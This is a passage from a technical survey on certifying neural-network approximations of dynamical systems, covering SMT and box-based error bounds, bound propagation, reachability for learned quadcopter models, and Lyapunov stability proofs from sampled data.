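The largest gap is about 0.011, at a level of about 0.74, so the query with ε = 0.02 is unsat.

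### Why a safety proof carries over

Take any motion of the true system that stays in X, and let d be the gap f(x) − N(x) at each moment. Then

```
x′ = f(x) = N(x) + d       with ‖d‖ ≤ ε
```

The true motion is therefore also a possible motion of a looser system, which follows N plus a disturbance d that can take any value up to ε at any moment. If the looser system cannot reach an unsafe state from any starting state, neither can the true system. For models that advance in discrete time steps, the error variables in the puck query serve as d.

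Suppose the tank's level starts between 0.5 and 0.6 and must stay below 1.5 for one unit of time. In this range N is at most 0.79, so even with the disturbance the level rises by at most 0.81 per unit of time and cannot exceed 1.41. N is also at least 0.275, so the level never falls and the motion stays where the bound holds. This proves that the real tank's level stays below 1.5, and the calculation contains no square root.

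An unsafe motion of the looser system may be a false alarm, because the looser system also has motions that the true system lacks. A smaller ε removes some of these extra motions but requires a more accurate network. If the real system has a disturbance, such as wind of strength up to δ, the gap between f and N must be at most ε − δ.

Like Cao and colleagues, Abate and colleagues define safety only for motions that stay in the region of interest.

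### Training against a solver

Abate and colleagues build an abstraction with the same kind of loop that Fossil uses. They train a network on sample values of f and set ε somewhat above the largest error among the samples. dReal then searches the whole region for an error larger than ε.

Once dReal returns unsat, a second program, SpaceEx, computes the reachable set of the looser system. SpaceEx works on systems that follow a different linear equation in each of several regions, as a ReLU network does. The network for a jet engine model had 26 neurons, each either active or inactive, which gives up to about 67 million patterns, but only eight occurred in the region of interest.

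For comparison, Abate and colleagues ran Flow\*, an established tool that computes reachable sets directly from the equations. The proofs cover between one and two units of time:

| System | State variables | Flow\* | Neural abstraction | Of which dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 s | 215 s | 194 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 62 s | 219 s | 177 s |
| Nested exponential | 2 | failed after 1,034 s | 308 s | 278 s |
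| Water tank | 1 | not applicable | 49 s | 0.001 s |
| Root system 1 | 2 | not applicable | 19 s | 0.5 s |
| Root system 2 | 2 | not applicable | 59 s | 15 s |

Flow\* needs the derivatives of f, but the last three systems contain roots whose slope is infinite at zero. On the nested exponential, its error estimates grew too large before the end of the time horizon. Using a network therefore helped with awkward equations but was not worth the time on the jet engine.

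Engineers could also get linear pieces without training by cutting the region into equal triangles and interpolating f between the corners. For the jet engine, 32 triangles give an error bound of 0.33, while networks with 27 pieces on average achieved 0.077. The triangles' bound comes from a general formula, so their actual error may be smaller. Training can place small pieces where f curves strongly and large ones elsewhere. Abate presents learning as a way to ease the usual trade-off between producing small abstractions slowly and producing very large ones quickly.

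The dReal column shows that the solver's running time limits how far the method scales. None of these networks had more than 28 neurons, and dReal took at least 80% of the total time on the first three systems. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, extended the approach to a water tank model with six state variables. Checking the error bound took 323 seconds on average and 1,619 seconds in the slowest successful run, and three runs exceeded the overall limit of 30 minutes. Five of the model's six equations are linear and the sixth contains a single square root, so a more strongly nonlinear model with six variables would probably be harder to check.

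### Replacing the equations by straight lines

dReal has to handle the curves of f and the neurons of N in one query. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, separate the two. They cover the region with boxes and replace f in each box by its tangent at the centre, together with limits on how far f can depart from that tangent. With these limits written as R_min and R_max, two queries are enough for each output coordinate:

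```
x in box   and   tangent(x) + R_max − N(x) ≥ ε
x in box   and   N(x) − tangent(x) − R_min ≥ ε
```

Since f is never above tangent + R_max, f − N is below ε throughout the box if the first query is unsat. If the second query is unsat, N − f is also below ε throughout the box. Both queries contain only linear constraints and ReLUs, so Marabou can decide them.

For the tank, one box can cover the whole range from 0.5 to 1.5. The tangent at x = 1 is 1 − 0.5x. The curve f bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent, and the distance between them is largest at the ends of the box. This distance is 0.043 at x = 0.5 and 0.025 at x = 1.5, so R_min is 0 and R_max is 0.043.

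With ε = 0.02, the first query is sat. At x = 1 the tangent and the network both equal 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.043. But f(1) is also exactly 0.5, so the network makes no error there and the counterexample is false. Splitting the box at x = 1 and drawing a new tangent in each half fixes this. R_max falls to 0.015 in the left half and 0.006 in the right. The left-hand sides of all four queries then stay below 0.012, so Marabou would return unsat for all four.

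If R_max − R_min exceeds ε, the program splits the box without running Marabou, as it would have done with the tank. It also splits the box if Marabou returns a counterexample that proves false when the program evaluates f and N at that point. If the counterexample is genuine, the program marks the box as failed and moves on to the others. With several input variables, it tests which one makes the tangent least accurate and halves the box along that variable.

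Each output coordinate has its own boxes, so f requires no splitting for a coordinate whose equation is linear. The boxes are independent, so several processors can check them in parallel. A similar idea can help verify systems controlled by a neural network. *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026) puts tight linear bounds around the known equations of motion of such systems.

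### dReal's limit, and the new method's

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their program with dReal on nine systems, with a limit of one hour. The large networks had three layers of 64 neurons. Times are in seconds, and three systems had no small network:

| System | State variables | Small network: new method | Small network: dReal | Large network: new method | Large network: dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
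| Water tank | 1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 459 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | – | – | 4.8 | 235 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 9.3 | 27 | 47 | over 1 h |
| Nested exponential | 2 | 9.2 | 10 | 14 | over 1 h |
| Root system 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 9.5 | over 1 h |
| Root system 2 | 2 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 40 | over 1 h |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | – | – | 134 | over 1 h |
| Coupled sines | 2 | – | – | 193 | over 1 h |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12.6 | 39 | 160 | over 1 h |

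dReal could handle only two of the large networks, which belong to the only two systems with a single state variable. In the car study, dReal handled a network with more neurons but only one hidden layer. The large networks here also had to meet stricter limits than the small ones (0.012 instead of 0.039 for the jet engine), so size alone may not explain the timeouts. dReal was faster on three of the small networks because translating a network for Marabou takes time.

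The revised version of the paper adds a model of a spacecraft orbiting the Earth under weak, continuous thrust. The model has seven inputs: five state variables and the strength and angle of the thrust. Its equations divide by the distance from the Earth and by the craft's mass, and they include the sine and cosine of the thrust angle. The program certified the network in 94.51 seconds. This proves that the network is close to the equations, but a claim about where the spacecraft goes would need a further proof.

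Cutting every axis into 16 parts gives 256 boxes with two inputs and about 268 million with seven, which can be far too many to check. The program avoided this for the spacecraft by splitting boxes only where the tangents were too inaccurate. Mathiesen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially when the equations are strongly nonlinear and every variable affects every other.

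One of their experiments came closer to this limit. The function f can itself be a network, for instance when engineers want to replace a large learned model with a small one that fits on a robot's computer. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and then trained a second network with five layers of 128 neurons to imitate the first. The small network has 66,947 parameters, 98.4% fewer than the large one.

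A ReLU network has kinks, so the usual formula for the remainder doesn't apply. The linear bounds came instead from CROWN, a method that works backwards through the large network layer by layer. The proof took 89 hours and 13 minutes and used more than 3.5 million boxes. It established an ε of 0.6 in a region 60 units wide in each direction.

A bound of 0.6 is loose for a step of 0.02 time units, especially in a chaotic system, where small errors grow quickly from step to step. It also limits only the difference between the small network and the large one. If the large network were proved to stay within some ε₁ of the Lorenz equations, the small one would stay within ε₁ + 0.6 of them, but the experiment includes no such proof.

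### Fifty future states from one run

So far, N has predicted one step or a rate of change. Mathiesen and colleagues also checked a network that receives one state and outputs the next 50, at intervals of 0.02 time units. The true system has two variables:

```
x₁′ = −0.05·x₁
x₂′ = −(x₂ − x₁²)
```

The network's design comes from Koopman theory, which describes nonlinear motion as linear motion in a different, usually larger, set of coordinates. Here one extra coordinate, z = x₁², is enough. By the chain rule, z′ = 2·x₁·x₁′ = −0.1·z, and the second equation becomes x₂′ = −x₂ + z, so all three equations are linear.

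In general nobody knows the right coordinates, so the network has to learn them. Its encoder turns the state into a longer list of numbers. A matrix then multiplies this list once per time step, and a decoder turns each result back into a predicted state.

To check step 50 directly, the solver needs the true state after 50 steps as a formula. This system has one. If the motion starts at (x₁, x₂), then after time t

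```
x₁(t) = x₁·e^(−0.05t)
x₂(t) = (x₂ − x₁²/0.9)·e^(−t) + (x₁²/0.9)·e^(−0.1t)
```

At each step the exponentials are fixed numbers, so x₁² is the only nonlinear term. Few nonlinear systems have an exact solution like this. Checking the others this way would first require proven bounds on the true trajectory.

The researchers trained the predictor on an existing dataset of trajectories, and its mean squared error on the validation data was 0.002. They checked it for all starting states with both variables between −0.5 and 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.1 for every coordinate of every predicted state. In the revised version of the paper, the check took 162.60 seconds, certified 99.03% of the domain and found 29 counterexamples.

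A counterexample is a starting state and one output coordinate that is off by more than 0.1. The 29 counterexamples came from only two starting states, both near a corner of the domain. A predicted trajectory that goes wrong usually does so at many steps, and each of them counts separately. The first version of the paper reported 1,955 counterexamples and 97.20% certified after 63.8 minutes, with the same tolerance and mean squared error. The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of a predictor's quality because it depends partly on how the program divides the boxes.

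### Why the average was no warning

A mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance of 0.1. But an error above 0.1 has a square above 0.01, five times the average, so up to a fifth of the validation predictions could have been that far off. The average also puts no useful limit on the size of rare errors. If one prediction in a thousand were wrong by 1.4 and the rest were exact, the mean squared error would still be about 0.002.

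Training doesn't reliably remove such errors, because it mostly reduces the average. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate would have preferred to minimise the largest error, but gradient descent needs a differentiable function, which the maximum isn't, so they used the mean squared error for most of their networks instead. Mathiesen and colleagues add the largest error in each batch of samples to the training loss, with a weight of 0.001. Large errors are more likely in the corners of the domain because training data are often sparse there.

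Samples can bound the worst error if one also knows how fast the error can change between them. The proof in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) measures the error on a regular grid and uses Lipschitz constants for f and N:

```
worst error ≤ largest error on the grid + (L_f + L_N) · (half the diagonal of a grid cell)
```

Suppose the two constants add up to 4 and the grid points are 0.01 apart in both directions. Half the diagonal of a grid cell is then about 0.0071, and the second term is 0.028. If no grid point has an error above 0.07, the error stays below 0.1 everywhere. For a domain one unit wide, this takes 10,201 grid points with two variables and more than 10¹⁴ with seven. The network's Lipschitz constant also has to be proved, since an estimate from samples could miss a steep spot just as the average did.

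### What a partial certificate is good for

When dReal finds a counterexample, it returns that one state, and the user learns nothing about the rest of the region. The box method continues after a failure and returns a list of boxes in which the bound holds. From any starting state in these boxes, all 50 predictions are within 0.1 of the true value in each coordinate. A planner could use the network for these starting states and solve the original equations for all others.

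This works particularly well for a predictor that outputs the whole trajectory, because only the starting state has to lie in a certified box. With a one-step model, the motion might start in a certified box and enter an uncertified one ten steps later.

Researchers can use the list of failed boxes to see where to improve the network. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest training with more examples from the corners or on a region larger than the one to be certified. Researchers can also accept a larger ε in the failed boxes, which strengthens the looser system's disturbance only in those boxes.

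The 99.03% figure is a share of the domain's area and does not measure how often predictions fail in use. Predictions would often fail for a system that usually started near the bad corner. But the program marks a whole box as failed if the predictor fails at even one state in it, so the predictor may be accurate in much of the remaining 0.97%.

The certificate covers one unit of time. To predict further ahead, one could feed the 50th state back into the network, but that state may already be off by 0.1 in each coordinate. The second run would therefore start from a small box of possible states, all of which would have to lie in the certified region. Its own errors would add to whatever the first error had grown into.

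## A quadcopter with learned dynamics: predictions many steps ahead

A quadcopter flying in a vertical plane has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the rates at which these three change. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons to predict the state 0.05 s ahead. One step is too short to show whether the quadcopter will hit an obstacle, so they applied the network 100 times in a row to cover five seconds of flight.

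In an SMT query with one copy of the network per step, 192 ReLUs give 3,840 possible splits over 20 steps and 19,200 over 100. The aircraft networks that Reluplex spent hours on had 300 ReLUs each. Bounds on the network's inputs determine the signs of many ReLU inputs, as they did for the puck. But the range of possible states usually widens with each step, so more signs remain undecided in later copies.

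Recent work on long predictions therefore computes reachable sets instead of solving one large query. For each step, a program calculates a region, usually a box, that is certain to contain every state the system could be in at that moment, though it may be larger than necessary. If none of the regions touches an obstacle, the system cannot collide at any of those moments. The regions can also be reused when the obstacles change. Nath and colleagues needed about 0.12 s to recheck a collection of stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles.

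### Boxes that grow when the true set does not

The fastest way to get these regions is to bound one step at a time. The program starts with a box, draws a new box around everything the model can output from it, and repeats. But the boxes can grow even when the motion doesn't spread out.

In a constructed example, a weight swings on a spring without friction. In suitable units, its position and velocity form a point that circles the origin. Suppose the point turns by 45° per step and starts somewhere in a square that reaches from −0.1 to 0.1 in both directions. The set of possible states is then always a square of the same size. After one step, this square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −0.141 to 0.141, which is √2 times as wide. The next step starts from the whole box, including corners that the weight can never reach, so the box around the turned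 square is larger still.

After eight steps the weight has made a full turn and every state is back where it started, but the box is now 16 times as wide as the original square. Shorter steps make this worse. At 4.5° per step, a full turn takes 80 steps and the box becomes about 335 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. The equations in the example are exact, so none of the growth comes from model error.

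Bounding all the steps together avoids the problem here. Eight turns of 45° make a full turn, which leaves every point in place, so the box for step 8 is the original square. With a network, this means working back through all the earlier copies of the network for every step, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### Lines instead of cases

Bound propagation is the usual way to compute such boxes for a network. A constructed example with two neurons shows how it works:

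```
h(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)        −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

The claim is that h never exceeds 0.6. Its true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The simplest version uses intervals: each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so h is at most 1. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it combines the first neuron's largest output with the second's smallest, and no single x produces both.

CROWN, the method that Mathiesen and colleagues used on their large Lorenz network, instead encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

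```
max(0, x)       ≤  (x + 1)/2
max(0, 2x − 1)  ≥  (2x − 1)/4

h(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4  =  0.75
```

The x cancels out because the lines, unlike the intervals, take into account that both neurons have the same input. The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph. The lower line can be the neuron's input times any slope between 0 and 1, and 1/4 gives the best result here. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

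Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the program has to split the problem at x = 0, which is the "branch" in branch-and-bound. If x is at most 0, both neurons output zero and h is 0. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x, and using a lower line with slope 1/2 for the second gives an upper bound on h of x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. So h is below 0.6 in both halves, which proves the claim without determining the sign of the second neuron's input in the right half.

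A program can split on the sign of a neuron, as here, or cut the range of an input in two. Cutting inputs works well for systems with few state variables. Either way, the subproblems are independent and bounding them is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many at once.

### What this gives up compared with SMT

Without splitting, bound propagation can only return "proved" or "unknown". The bound of 0.75, for example, did not mean that h exceeds 0.6 anywhere. Tools therefore look for counterexamples separately, by sampling or by following gradients. With splitting, the method can be complete for ReLU networks, because enough splits turn the network into linear pieces. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT always reaches a verdict on such networks if it has enough time. Tanh stays curved no matter how many times a program splits, so the program may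 run forever on a claim with no margin.

The faster verifiers are also less numerically precise. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, calculates with numbers rounded to 32 or 64 bits. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. An exact SMT solver for linear or polynomial arithmetic makes no rounding errors.

The queries are also simpler than SMT formulas. Most network verifiers have accepted only linear conditions, so anyone who needs a nonlinear condition has to build it into the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of power-grid problems that does this. The physical constraints contain sines and products, which the old query language could not express, so the proposers added layers that calculate how badly the network's answer violates them. The squared distance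 in the puck query could be added in the same way. VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows nonlinear conditions, and four of the 30 sets of problems in 2026 existed only in the new format.

NeuralSAT combines SMT solving with bound propagation. It searches through the cases and learns from each conflict, as an SMT solver does, but uses bounds to test whether a combination of cases is possible. It came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both times. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appears in neither ranking.

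The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers notice a false claim of proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input has to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

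The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for it allow only one pixel to change. The problem set closest to this section's topic contains a learned model of a planar quadcopter and is listed with 275 parameters. The task is to check whether a Lyapunov function has the properties needed for stability in a ring around the resting point. The set has 80 problems, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds. Like a barrier certificate, a proof based on a Lyapunov function doesn't need the long chain of copies.

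### Training a controller to be provable

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, dealt with the chain of copies by changing the controller. They took a conventionally trained controller and used α,β-CROWN to bound where it could take the quadcopter after one step, then two steps, and so on. Whenever the bounds overlapped an obstacle, they trained the controller further to reduce the overlap, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable functions of the controller's weights. They also kept a list of starting regions that had come close to failing, so that training for later steps would not undo the proofs for earlier ones.

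The method saves time by cutting the prediction into blocks of several steps and using the box at the end of one block as the start of the next. For the planar quadcopter, 20 rounds of training with 20-step predictions took 20 seconds with blocks and 152 seconds without them. Going from 10 steps to 20 without blocks roughly quadrupled the time. The blocks bring back some of the wrapping effect, but training also pushes the controller towards motions with tight boxes.

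The researchers proved that the planar quadcopter, which has six state variables, stays safe among five fixed obstacles for 50 steps of 0.02 s, or one second. The starting region was a metre wide horizontally. One controller covered 97.6% of this region, and four controllers, each for its own part, covered all of it. With the best of five other training methods, the proof covered only 14 steps. For a quadcopter in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, the proof covered 15 steps, or 0.3 s. A single controller would have covered 74.7% of the starting region. The researchers also simulated flights from ten million sampled starting states and found no violation in 500 steps.

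Safety proofs often fail more because of loose bounds than because of the controller. One of the other methods produced a planar controller that was safe for 50 steps from 99.9% of the sampled starts, but α,β-CROWN could prove this for only 60.4% of the region. Loose bounds probably account for most of the difference.

All these proofs are about ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues assume that the networks describe the dynamics exactly, and give no bound on how far they differ from the equations of flight. The networks are small, with two layers of 6 neurons for the planar quadcopter and two layers of 16 for the other.

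### Five seconds of flight

Nath and colleagues wanted to use flight plans from generative models, such as diffusion models, which can also produce images. These planners can have millions of parameters, far too many for a verifier to analyse over a long flight. The researchers therefore leave the planner out of the verification. They treat one finished plan as a fixed list of points and verify a small network that steers the quadcopter along it.

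In the run with learned dynamics, the steering network had two layers of 16 neurons. The program bounded all 100 steps as one function, so it never had to draw a box around an intermediate state and start again from there. It did cut the starting box into pieces to tighten the bounds. These are the results for the quadcopters:

| Dynamics | State variables | Starting position | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
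| Learned network | 6 | ±0.05 m | 25 | 60 s |
| Known equations | 6 | ±0.15 m | 4 | 123 s |
| Known equations | 12 | ±0.10 m | 4 | 2,153 s |

The learned model took less time than the equations, but on an easier task, with a starting area a ninth of the size and disturbances of at most 0.01 instead of 0.25. A wheeled robot provides a fairer comparison, since both runs used the same starting box and disturbances. Computing the bounds for the robot took 52 seconds with a learned model and 101 seconds with the equations, so replacing equations with a network does not necessarily slow the calculation.

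Larger steering networks followed the plans more closely but had looser bounds. When the planning network had three layers of 256 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

In another test, the computed set overlapped the obstacle, and a million simulated flights included only seven collisions. Those collisions are the evidence of danger. The overlap cannot certify that a collision is possible, although Nath and colleagues present it that way, because it may be a false alarm. It did prevent a false claim of safety, which a smaller number of simulations might have encouraged.

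The proof with learned dynamics again covers only the network. Nath and colleagues trained it on data from the known equations but did not prove how far its predictions can differ from them. The disturbances could serve as error variables, like those in the puck query, but in this run they affect only the three rates of change. If the network mispredicts the position or tilt by even a tiny amount, the proof does not cover the real motion. Proving an error bound might be feasible, since Mathiesen and colleagues certified a spacecraft model with seven inputs and this network has eight (six state variables and two controls). Adding the bound as a disturbance on all six variables would widen the computed sets, which might then touch the obstacle.

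### Passing on a tilted shape

It is possible to bound one step at a time without drawing an upright box after each. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the set of possible states by a linear formula plus a small box:

```
state = c + A·z + r        z in the starting box, r in a small box
```

For the weight on the spring, c and r are zero and A is the rotation so far. The formula describes the tilted square exactly at every step, so the square doesn't grow. A network isn't exactly linear, so each step adds to r, which can still widen from step to step.

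Shen and Chou tested their tool, DiffReach, on 128 starting boxes and a network with three layers of 96 neurons. Over ten steps, its sets were slightly larger than those CROWN produced by bounding all the steps together, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. Splitting the input adds little time on a graphics processor. In one test, splitting it into eight pieces reduced the volume of the sets from 92 to 28 and increased the time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

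The tool can also handle equations in continuous time, where its sets include the motion between control steps, but it failed most often in this setting. In long predictions for a quadcopter with known equations and a neural controller, 42% of the runs ended with an infinitely large set. Such a set is correct, since it contains every possible state, but it proves nothing. Splitting the ranges of the three angles reduced the failures to 24%. In a separate test on a quadcopter's equations, immrax, an interval-based tool, returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases.

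The learned quadcopter model did much better. Even when the prediction was five times as long as in the main tests, the computed volume was typically only 1.9 times the volume that sampled flights filled. But this model has only three state variables, the position coordinates. It takes velocity commands as input, and a separate controller handles tilt and spin, so the model omits the variables that make a quadcopter hard to predict. The largest system in the study, six quadcopters coupled as if by springs, had 72 state variables. DiffReach bounded 100 steps of its motion in 0.2 seconds, but the system appears to follow given equations, so this result doesn't show that learned models with 72 variables can be bounded as easily.

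The calculation is fast enough for a planner to use during operation. A robot arm pushing a T-shaped block across a table replanned about ten times a second, using a learned model with five state variables. Shen and Chou had trained the model to keep its reachable sets small as well as to predict accurately, which made it slightly less accurate. The planner penalizes plans whose reachable sets overlap a forbidden area but does not rule them out, so the robot may still carry out a plan that has not been proven safe.

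Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. The block's motion depends on friction and on exactly where the arm touches it, and there is no trusted equation for a solver to compare with the model. They suggest enlarging the reachable sets by an error bound estimated from data.

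## Dynamics known only from data

For a system like the pushed block, engineers have only measurements, each of which gives the true dynamics f at a single state and control input. The error bound must hold at unmeasured points as well. Engineers can derive such a bound from the measurements if they assume a limit on how fast f can change between measured points.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) base a stability proof on this assumption. They train two networks. The first, φ, has 100 to 200 hidden neurons and predicts the rate of change of the state from the state x and the control input u. The second has six hidden neurons and learns a Lyapunov function V, which should fall along every motion until the system comes to rest. They also train a controller that computes u from x at the same time.

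Since φ is only approximately right, V could fall along the predicted motion and still rise along the real one. V therefore has to fall at a rate of at least β, a margin that depends on the model's error. dReal searches for a violation:

```
x₁² + x₂² ≥ ε   and   (V(x) ≤ 0   or   V′(x) ≥ −β)
```

Here V′ is the rate at which V changes if the state moves as φ predicts. As in Fossil, the program adds counterexamples to the training data. It also recalculates β in each round.

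The first condition leaves out a ball around the resting point. Motion slows to a standstill there, so V cannot keep falling at a fixed rate. (The paper gives the ball's radius as ε, but the query compares ε with the squared distance. With ε = 0.1, it leaves out a ball of radius 0.316.)

### From the samples to every state

Take any state and input (x, u), and let (y, v) be the nearest sample. Let d be a distance that no pair exceeds from its nearest sample. (The paper calls it δ, which is also its symbol for dReal's precision.) The model's error at (x, u) can then be split into three parts:

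```
f(x,u) − φ(x,u)  =    f(x,u) − f(y,v)      size at most K_f·d
                   +  f(y,v) − φ(y,v)      size at most α
                   +  φ(y,v) − φ(x,u)      size at most K_φ·d
```

The first part is how much the true dynamics f can change between the sample and the new point. This is at most K_f·d, where K_f is the Lipschitz constant of f and d is the distance between the two points. The second part is the model's error at the sample, which is measurable, and α is the largest such error over all samples. The third part is how much the network's output can change over the same distance, which is at most K_φ·d. The total error is therefore at most K_f·d + α + K_φ·d, the same kind of bound that the earlier grid method gave for known equations.

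The remaining step connects this error to V. V's rate of change is again its slope times the state's rate of change, so if the slope is never larger than M, an error in the predicted motion changes V's rate by at most M times the error. The proof therefore requires

```
K_f·d + α + K_φ·d  <  β/M
```

The true rate then differs from the predicted one by less than β. dReal has shown that the predicted rate is below −β, so the true rate is negative. A steeper V needs a larger margin, so the training also penalises steepness.

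One of the experiments is a robot that follows a circular path of radius 1. Its state consists of a distance error and a heading error, which together must lie in a disc of radius 0.8. The input is a turning rate between −5 and 5. The paper gives K_f as less than 45, K_φ = 108, d = 0.0001, α = 0.007, M = 4.43 and β = 0.1:

```
K_f·d + α + K_φ·d  =  0.0045 + 0.007 + 0.0108  =  0.0223
β/M                =  0.1 / 4.43               =  0.0226
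```

The condition holds, but with only about 0.0003 to spare. At the given α and β, d could hardly be any larger.

### How many samples that takes

A d of 0.0001 means that balls of that radius around the samples cover every permitted combination of state and input. The disc of states has an area of about 2.01 and the inputs span a length of 10, so the volume to cover is about 20.1. Each ball has a volume of about 4.2 × 10⁻¹², so covering the space would take 4.8 trillion balls even if they could fill it without overlapping. A regular cubic grid needs about 13 trillion samples. If 4.8 trillion samples were drawn at random, about 37% of the volume would remain uncovered.

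Zhou and colleagues state a sample count only for a different experiment. They used nine million samples for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and no control input. The same number in the path-following problem would leave some pair at least 0.008 from its nearest sample, and the error bound would be about 1.25, or 55 times the limit.

The certificate concerns the robot with its final controller, so the samples only have to cover the pairs (x, u) that can occur under that controller. The controller chooses one input for each state, so these pairs form a surface in the three-dimensional space. Most of the surface is steep, because the controller swings from one extreme turning rate to the other within a narrow band of states. The surface has an area of about 16.7, so covering it takes at least 530 million samples. A robot that recorded a thousand samples a second would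 need six days, compared with about 150 years for the full volume.

These samples can be collected only after training has fixed the controller. If they reveal an error larger than α, the margin may be too small and training has to start again. The paper describes a different procedure, which determines α from a large test set spread uniformly over states and inputs. A computer could evaluate trillions of simulated samples, so the stated d could be achieved. But without a sample count or other evidence of coverage, the certificate shows only that the system is stable if the samples are that dense.

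The inverted pendulum in the same study needs even more samples, at least 3.8 quadrillion, to cover all states and inputs with its d of 0.00005. Much of this is due to the network, because the bound on K_φ is 634, while K_f is about 33. If K_φ were also 33, d could be ten times as large, and a thousandth of the samples would be enough. The paper proves that networks with a Lipschitz constant close to that of f exist, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find one.

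### What the proof takes for granted

The largest assumption is that someone knows K_f. In the experiments, the researchers calculated it from the equations of motion, which the method otherwise treats as unknown. Path following shows how hard it would be to guess. For a robot moving at speed 1 with distance error e and heading error θ, the heading error changes at the rate

```
θ′ = u − cos θ / (1 − e)
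```

On the path, where e and θ are zero, a small change in e changes this rate by about the same amount. At e = 0.8 the effect is 25 times as large, because the robot is close to the centre of the circle. A K_f estimated only from measurements near the path would be far too small.

The method also assumes that the linearization, the linear equations that describe small movements around the resting point, is known. These equations provide the initial controller. They are also needed for the ball that dReal does not check, because the proof assumes that a standard linear analysis guarantees that the system returns to rest from anywhere in that ball.

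Finally, the data contain no noise. Each simulated sample gives the exact rate of change, so α is the model's exact error there. A possible error of 0.0003 in the measured rates would be enough to use up the slack in the path-following inequality. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave noisy measurements and real machines to future work. They report that all three Lyapunov functions are valid for the true equations. This is good evidence that the functions are right, but an engineer without the equations could not repeat the check.

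### Why data alone cannot bound the error

Suppose engineers measure the puck's sideways drift at every centimetre along the table, and their model matches every measurement exactly. The real drift could still be

```
drift(x) = model(x) + c·sin(100πx)
```

with x in metres. The sine is zero at every whole centimetre, so the measurements are the same whether c is 0, 0.01 or 1,000. Halfway between two measurements, the model is wrong by c. Measuring at every millimetre would rule out this function but not the one with sin(1000πx).

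The same trick works for any finite set of measurement points x₁ to xₙ, however they are chosen. The polynomial c·(x − x₁)·(x − x₂)·…·(x − xₙ) is zero at all of them, and increasing c makes it as large as we like in between. The polynomial is also smooth, so assuming that f is smooth does not help without a numerical bound on its derivatives.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the model's error can change with distance. If the limit is 2 units per metre, the error can grow to at most 0.01 in the half centimetre between a measurement and the midpoint, which excludes every c above 0.01. On a real table, a drop of oil between two measured points could break this assumption, and the data would not show it.

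One also cannot determine the Lipschitz constant from the data. One can estimate it by dividing the change in f between each pair of samples by their distance and taking the largest ratio, but an unsampled pair may have a larger one. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this estimate as a lower bound, whereas a proof needs an upper bound. For the puck, the error is zero at every measurement, so the estimated Lipschitz constant of the error would also be zero.

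### Estimating the constant statistically

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, try to get from the lower bound to an upper one with statistics. They also change which constant they need. Instead of adding K_f and K_φ, they use the Lipschitz constant L of the error f − φ:

```
error  ≤  L·d + α
```

L is at most K_f + K_φ and can be far smaller, because the slopes of the model and the true dynamics mostly cancel if both rise and fall in the same places. In the path-following problem, K_f + K_φ was 153. If L had been 1 instead, d could have been 0.0156, and a cubic grid of about 3.5 million samples would have covered the whole volume.

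To estimate L, they draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope of the error in each batch. Extreme value theory gives three possible distributions for such maxima when the batches are very large. One of them has a finite upper limit, which here is L. They fit this distribution to the recorded maxima, test the fit, and add a margin for its uncertainty, chosen so that the estimate should be at least L with a probability of 97.5%.

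The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for parts of the model. If the three estimates are independent, the probability that all are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%. In that case the guarantee holds for as long as the robot runs. The remaining 7% is a one-time chance that the guarantee is void, not a risk on each trip. But these probabilities are exact only as the batch size approaches infinity. If all the random pairs miss a small region where the error changes sharply, the maxima may fit the distribution perfectly and still give an estimate that is too low.

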